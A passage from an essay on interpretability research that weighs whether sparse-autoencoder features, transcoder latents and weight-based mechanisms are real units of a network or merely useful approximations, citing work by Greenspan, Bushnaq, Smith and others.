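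In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai brought features back into the method. A weight matrix can be divided in many ways, and they narrowed the choice by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated this on Qwen-3-8B, a far larger model. If the choice of decomposition depends on features, then mechanisms can't simply replace features as the units. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the parts they identify are strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms only if one accepts that networks outside toy settings have such mechanisms. Elhage and colleagues had relied on a similar assumption about features.

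### The case for refinement

In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues presented the path from superposition to sparse autoencoders as a model for other research in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Researchers had borrowed compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics, and built a tool for real language models less than a year after the toy model. Greenspan and colleagues credit the close connection between theory and experiment, the clear goals, and the choice of a method that could run on large models.

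Smith agreed with much of this. In the discussion of his essay, he called the work "genuinely quite great science" because the toy model gave reasons to expect that a method like the sparse autoencoder would find interesting directions, and the method did find them. His praise is the best evidence for the refinement reading, since he is a critic and the search could have failed.

Greenspan and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that the hypothesis was right as well as productive. First, people could interpret the latents. Second, a sparse dictionary compressed a model's activations more efficiently than principal component analysis did, and compressed them better than it compressed random data with the same variances and correlations. The comparison with random data shows that the activations have structure beyond simple correlations, but not that a layer has more features than dimensions,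 because other structure, such as clusters, could also make sparse compression work well.

Greenspan and colleagues also say that "feature" means a known property of the data in the toy model but a dictionary direction in a sparse autoencoder, and that researchers often justify the link between the two in an unprincipled way. They add that different dictionaries give different results and may not reflect what the model computes. They are therefore praising a way of doing research, and someone could accept everything they say and still think the claim about features had lost content.

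Greenspan and colleagues propose borrowing renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to describe one system at different scales and work out which fine details they can ignore. When a larger dictionary replaces a "scientist" latent with latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, most researchers see a fault called splitting. Greenspan and colleagues compare it to seeing the same thing at a higher resolution. If they are right, the claim would change again, because each scale would have its own list of features and there would be no single fundamental list.

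That could be a good correction or a way to excuse any list of features. Which it is depends on whether researchers can find the network's own scales without choosing them to suit the dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues don't know what those scales are, but they say that if discarding the supposedly irrelevant details makes the model much worse, researchers have probably chosen the wrong scale or the wrong notion of relevance.

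Anthropic's researchers kept working with features. In 2025 work that Barez and colleagues describe, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced how features influence one another while a model answers a particular prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers with a small number of active latents. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's latent, a transcoder's latent stands for a step of the computation. It can also affect the output of several layers, which was a practical response to cross-layer superposition. Sharkey, who was announcing a crisis, called the research "very nice work" and agreed that the second wave was still making progress.

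Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder replaces part of the model with a network of a different form, which may compute things in a way the original can't. In their own comparison, parameter decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders for the same number of active parts when they trained each method in its usual way. It had no clear advantage when they trained the methods for the same objective, although transcoders did worse on an objective they had not been trained for.

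The researchers also tested how readable the units were by showing a language model five passages, four that activated a given unit and one that didn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. After they ignored weak ratings, the parts of the weights scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. In a small model, the supposed successor to features was not clearly better than features at what they already did well.

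Anthropic's researchers also changed what they meant by a feature. Smith noted that Olah had already proposed a notion of linear representation broader than a single direction, and Wes Gurnee and colleagues later described one of Anthropic's models as representing the character count on a curved surface. This change is plausibly a refinement because it had a consequence that others could check, which is that curves are split among latents. That reading is less plausible for changes that only expand what counts as a feature.

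### Useful features and real ones

Some researchers, including researchers at Google DeepMind, avoid the dispute by taking the pragmatic position that features need only be useful. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches to the field and associate it with safety interventions that researchers judge by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. They contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Smith came close to the pragmatic position in his later review. He thought sparse autoencoders were most useful as an approximation for exploring and debugging a model, rather than as a way to find its true variables, and he left open whether they had been worthwhile.

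The pragmatic position can fail, though it can look like the last stage of protection. Pragmatists never said that latents were real, so no result about instability or splitting can refute them. But they defend latents as useful tools, so they have to count it as a loss when latents do worse than prompts or probes, whereas someone who believes in superposition can blame the dictionary.

The position becomes evasive only if researchers use it selectively, for example by calling features the units of neural networks when results are good and just a convenient description when results are bad. *Zoom In* allowed for this in 2020 by presenting its claims both as empirical and as advice on how to understand networks.

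Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a useful explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, describes step by step how those entities cause the behavior, and could turn out to be false. Latents meet some of these conditions better than others. Steering shows that many latents affect a model's output. Whether they are real entities is much less certain, because half of a dictionary may not reappear when researchers retrain it. Falsifiability depends on what researchers would accept as a failure, which they have rarely specified in advance.

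The appropriate standard depends on what a researcher wants to show. Smith distinguished between finding examples of worrying behavior and guaranteeing that there is none. A researcher who finds a direction for deception, and confirms that changing it changes the model's behavior, has learned something important even if the direction isn't a fundamental unit. But certifying that a model contains no deception requires a complete inventory of whatever the model computes with, not just a useful approximation.
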